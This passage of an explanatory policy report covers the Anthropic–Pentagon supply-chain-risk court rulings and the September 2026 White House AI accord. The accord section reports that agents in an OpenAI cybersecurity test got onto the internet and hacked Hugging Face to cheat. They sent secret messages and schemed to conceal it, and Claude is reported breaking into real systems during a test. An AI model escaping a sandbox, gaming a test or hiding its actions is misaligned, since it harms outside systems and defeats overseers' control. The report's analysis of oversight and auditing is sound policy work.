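The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that § 3252 requires a hostile motive, but it held that the 2018 law does not. Congress gave only the appeals court the power to review designations under the 2018 law. So Anthropic is designated a supply-chain risk under that law but not under § 3252.

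The wording of the statutes does not explain everything, however. The courts also disagreed about why the government acted:

- Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link, and held that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term.
- The department kept negotiating after Anthropic had aired its views. The D.C. Circuit took this as evidence that speech was not the problem. Lin thought it showed that officials could live with Anthropic's contract position and were punishing its publicity.
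- Lin held that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the department needed to move quickly.

The timing fits either account. Hegseth acted one day after Amodei's public refusal, but also on the deadline he had set in private three days earlier. The memorandum cites both the terms and the press as reasons. The courts may have differed partly because Lin had the president's and Hegseth's posts before her as official acts, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

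Because the government needed to win only once, the department can in practice still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. It cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, so a contractor may use Claude in unrelated business, according to Mondaq. Steptoe noted in mid-October that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

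On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought this one likely to succeed because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

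### The case against a supplier's veto

Gantt calls Anthropic's limits "reverse regulation", in which a private company sets rules for public institutions. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. The limits are also fragile, because Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its promise to pause training, and another company can sell what Anthropic withholds. Gantt worries most that people will treat such contracts as a substitute for laws.

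This objection is strong against a company that chooses which military operations to allow. If suppliers could approve one raid and block the next, their executives would be making foreign policy. Anthropic says it has never done this, and the two limits were in its terms before the department signed. A fixed limit that the customer knows about in advance is much closer to an ordinary condition of sale.

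A condition of sale is a veto only if the customer cannot buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI signed almost at once. The objection would have more force if the few companies able to build frontier models all refused the same use, because their shared policy would then bind the country without a vote. Karp and Zamiska's claim that engineers owe the nation their help is also most persuasive in that case.

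Allowing "all lawful uses" also has a democratic weakness. The executive branch initially decides what is lawful, often in secret. Legislators can correct it only if they find out that it stretched the law, and the public may not learn of it until years later.

### The case against punishing refusal

Both courts accepted that the department may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, so the dispute is over the penalties beyond that. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that all the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times as much. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. But Lin's injunction had blocked the widest measures for most of that time.

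Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, warns that officials do harm when they make flimsy security allegations against businesses. Lawyers for other contractors worry about how far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning reaches. National Law Review suggests that a software company might count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying its bills. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm might also count if it will not send staff into a war zone without protection.

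The government can fairly answer that it cannot fight a war with software that might refuse an order, and that it needs to act before a failure. An ordinary cancellation of its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supplied. These arguments justify removing Claude from military systems, but not Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which no court has upheld.

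Punishment also affects other voluntary agreements. Anthropic kept its testing agreement with CAISI throughout the dispute, and by April the National Security Agency was using Mythos, so the government still had the company's cooperation. But an AI developer watching the dispute would have reason to accept the government's next voluntary request and keep any objections private. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Officials would get signatures more easily, but they would be less able to tell which companies agreed and which were afraid.

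Congress could remove much of the conflict by deciding when the military may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a human decision. Gantt prefers this answer, which would bind OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Someone with a security clearance would still have to check that the department obeyed.

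## The September 2026 White House accord

In July 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over who controls a model in military use, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped its control. Several hundred agents, AI models that carry out computer tasks on their own, had been taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reported that the agents exchanged over 70,000 secret messages about cheating and schemed to hide what they had done.

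Other developers soon reported similar cases. Infosecurity Magazine counted four at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test to the internet. Claude discounted evidence that the systems it was breaking into were real. Anthropic called this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, and OpenAI paused training of its latest models after cases involving US government websites became public.

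Companies had been promising since 2023 to test their models for hacking ability, and these break-ins happened during such tests. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that the companies discovered nearly all of the break-ins only afterwards. OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack.

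On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He wanted regulation requiring every American frontier developer to disclose more, accept outside audits and give evaluators a permanent place inside the company, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Amodei's plan needed a law because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. But President Trump, who had called the reports of misbehaving agents a "HOAX", opposed new federal rules, and he invited the companies' leaders to lunch.

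### Four layers

After the lunch on 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Super intelligence is Trump's new name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not take part.

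The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways";
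2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model in training connects to a server it should not be able to reach, the controls should raise an alarm and cut the connection. The internal team checks that they did so and that an engineer has closed the gap. The auditor searches the records for similar cases that raised no alarm, and the board committee can ask the chief executive to explain them. Banks organise their defences against bad loans and fraud in much the same way, but they also answer to government examiners, who can order changes.

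The auditor and the board committee are new. In 2023 the companies promised tests by outside experts, but nobody had to review how a company was run. The companies also accepted a moral duty more openly than in 2023, when only the government's preface mentioned duties. They signed the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The four layers omit several earlier promises, such as protecting model weights and publishing test results. They also omit the main promise from Seoul, to hold back a model that a company cannot make safe enough. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, noticed that the slowdown the companies had wanted two weeks earlier was missing too.

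The accord's third layer requires only "independent assessments", which an auditor could make on a short annual visit. Amodei and Altman separately promised to embed evaluators. Sanger treats these promises as part of the accord, writing that it goes further than the 2023 commitments because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle.

### What the companies left undefined

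The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out that the companies did not define "robust internal controls" or "alignment", or propose a way to measure either. A developer could therefore call its controls robust whether it automatically cuts off any test in which a model tries to contact an outside server or it has an employee read a sample of the logs every month.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes a harsher criticism. Its author negotiated agreements with companies for the federal committee that screens foreign investment, where the law requires any such agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The author objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly and set standards. This is slightly unfair,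 because the companies also wrote that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. But the terms of that commitment have no agreed meaning, so it is hard to say what would break it.

The word "independent" has the same problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the companies did not settle who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. It could also request an audit of only its biology filters and let customers assume the audit covered everything. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from strict auditor qualifications, but the gap is easy to see in the text.

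No signatory has to publish an audit. Audit reports go to the board committee, whose members owe their duties to the company. The companies also did not agree on any penalties. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He also expected the companies to police one another, as nuclear operators do through INPO, but no signatory gained the right to inspect another.

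### The dates

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed some deadlines. According to CNA (2026), the White House announced that each company would do the following:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its technical controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

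The companies promised "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls, according to the White House wording quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. So the controls have no date yet.

The dates make parts of the accord much easier to check. For example, each company promised to hire an auditor by 1 January, though not to name the firm. Oddly, the auditor is due a month before the standards it is supposed to audit against. That could be useful if auditors help to write demanding standards, but it also lets a company choose an auditor first and then agree with it on what to examine. A committee of each company's own board reviews whether the company has complied.

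### Who has already acted

AP noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. OpenAI's board, for example, set up a safety committee in 2024. A company could therefore meet some of the deadlines by renaming existing arrangements.

Anthropic has publicly done the most. The six METR employees it admitted in October have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review, but under the new terms it can only black out material in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and some details of model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, and that METR researchers who work with Anthropic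 on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because they work for the government.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer may depend on the evaluator. Besides METR, Anthropic has brought in the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since forming a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

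*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how assessors can have incentives to favour a developer. An assessor may depend on the developer's contracts, hold its shares or hope for a job there. The paper cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked fraud at the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so an honest audit could have cost the firm more than the audit fee.

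METR is in a better position because it is a nonprofit and can publish without permission. But if METR published a damning report and Anthropic then did not renew the arrangement, the company would still satisfy the accord as long as it hired someone else.

A completely independent auditor would also be limited by the science of AI testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that testing becomes less accurate as systems grow more complex, and called evaluating groups of agents "a mess". The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together.

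This problem is less serious for the accord than it appears, because the outside auditor's task is to assess a company's controls, which are easier to check than a model's behaviour. An auditor cannot prove that a model will never try to leave a test environment, but it can check whether the environment has a working internet connection, which was the mistake in Anthropic's four cases. Financial auditors similarly check whether two people must approve a large payment, without predicting which employee will steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products and the food supply.

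### Enforcing a moral promise

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump's phrase "morally binding" suggests that none exist. But American law can sometimes apply to a company that breaks a public promise, and Londono has raised the possibility that it could apply here.

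The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Since the late 1990s it has used this power against companies that broke their own published promises, mostly about privacy. To prove deception, it must show that a company made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer, and that it mattered to customers' choices.

An FTC lawyer would find some useful material in the accord. The signatories wrote that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and Mark Zuckerberg posted that the audits "should give people more confidence" in the technology. A company's lawyer would reply that "robust" is a matter of opinion and that customers do not choose a chatbot because its maker signed the accord.

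The December promises would be easier to enforce. A developer might announce on 31 December that it has an independent auditor and tell hospitals so when it sells them a model. If it has given the auditor no access to anything, it has made a false statement of fact to customers who probably cared about it.

The penalty would come slowly, however. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and the company risks fines if it breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. A company can also avoid the penalty by openly withdrawing a promise, since it then deceives nobody. Finally, the law on deception protects customers, but the victims of a runaway agent may never have bought anything from its developer.

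The FTC began investigating AI companies before the accord. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is not an accusation, but investigators who obtain internal documents can compare them with the companies' public statements, which no outsider could do under the 2023 scheme.

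Politics could make the FTC more or less likely to act. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. An administration that prefers self-policing may not want the FTC to pursue a signatory. It may be more eager to pursue Anthropic, which it has been fighting in court all year.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

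Private lawsuits do not depend on the administration. On the day of the signing, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. Duball calls the case a class action, but Politico describes a suit by a single organisation seeking a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission.

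Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's law against computer crime, not on the accord or any other promise. That law forbids knowingly getting into a computer system without permission. OpenAI's obvious defence is that the agents did it. A California law in force since January 2026 blocks part of that defence by barring a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

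OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and it has two good lines of defence. The first rests on the word "knowingly". The new law stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST may still have to prove that the company knew what the agents were doing. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI turned off the filters that normally restrict hacking and then failed to supervise the agents closely. That sounds more like carelessness than knowledge, and testers often have to turn such filters off to measure what a model can do.

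The second is that nobody hacked LASST, and California's unfair competition law lets a private party sue only if it has lost money or property. LASST argues that it spent staff time and resources responding to the incident. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance.

Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known incident, would have had a much simpler case, but it said it would not sue. In September, Nvidia, which signed the accord alongside OpenAI, agreed to buy Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that he decided it was important that "somebody do it".

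Investors can also sue over false statements that affected what they paid for shares. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The accord's board committee could also help shareholders who sue directors for ignoring a serious risk. Directors of a company without such a committee can say that nobody told them about a problem, although in the Blue Bell case the lack of any reporting system counted against the board. Directors who received an auditor's warning and did nothing would be harder to defend. Any money from either kind of suit would go to investors or the company, and people harmed by a model would have to bring their own case.

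The accord differs from the 2023 commitments mainly in who does the checking:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| **What companies promise** | Eight things, including tests, security for weights and public reports | Internal controls, a team, an auditor and a board committee |
| **Can an outsider check?** | Only from what companies publish | Perhaps whether an auditor exists, but not what it found unless the company or auditor publishes it |
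| **Who checks** | The company | The company, an auditor it chooses and its own board |
| **What follows a breach** | Criticism, and possibly FTC action | The same, with a better paper trail for the FTC and shareholders |
| **Who can leave** | Any company | Any company |

### A first step, or a substitute?

Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was more enthusiastic, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safe development and that this was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

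Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race that he thinks drives developers to make unsafe decisions that harm the public. Ben Buchanan helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic. He told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough and followed them with the executive order that Trump later revoked.

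Liability and regulation would fix different weaknesses in the accord. Liability would make a developer pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face whether or not it had hired an auditor, which gives it a reason to hire a good one. But liability applies only after the harm, and only if a victim sues. Regulation could define what counts as an independent auditor and specify who reads the report. Representative Ro Khanna of California wants auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International. That would solve much of the secrecy problem without publishing anything useful to hackers. The NRC has similar access to INPO's reports on nuclear plants, which the public cannot read.

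Sacks is right that the accord was quick. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI and called consensus "elusive", so the accord probably did not displace a federal law that was about to pass. It could still make one less likely if legislators decide that it has dealt with the problem. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the signatories wrote that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they did not say when or what would have to happen first.

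### Agreements between governments

The accord covers six American companies, and developers in China and Europe have made no such promise. Sacks's doubts about international agreements have some support. Sanger reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September produced only one concrete result on AI, a plan for experts from the two countries to meet. The Biden administration took about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence, which said that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

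On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The four layers of the White House accord do not include such disclosure, although the accord followed a summer of incidents that companies had chosen to disclose.

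Governments would make the promises in Manchester, and unlike Nvidia or Meta, they can turn their promises into law, though they can also sign a declaration and then pass no legislation. Business Quarter reported that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. The law may therefore not require a developer in London to hire an auditor until after the deadline the signatories in Washington have set themselves for hiring one voluntarily.
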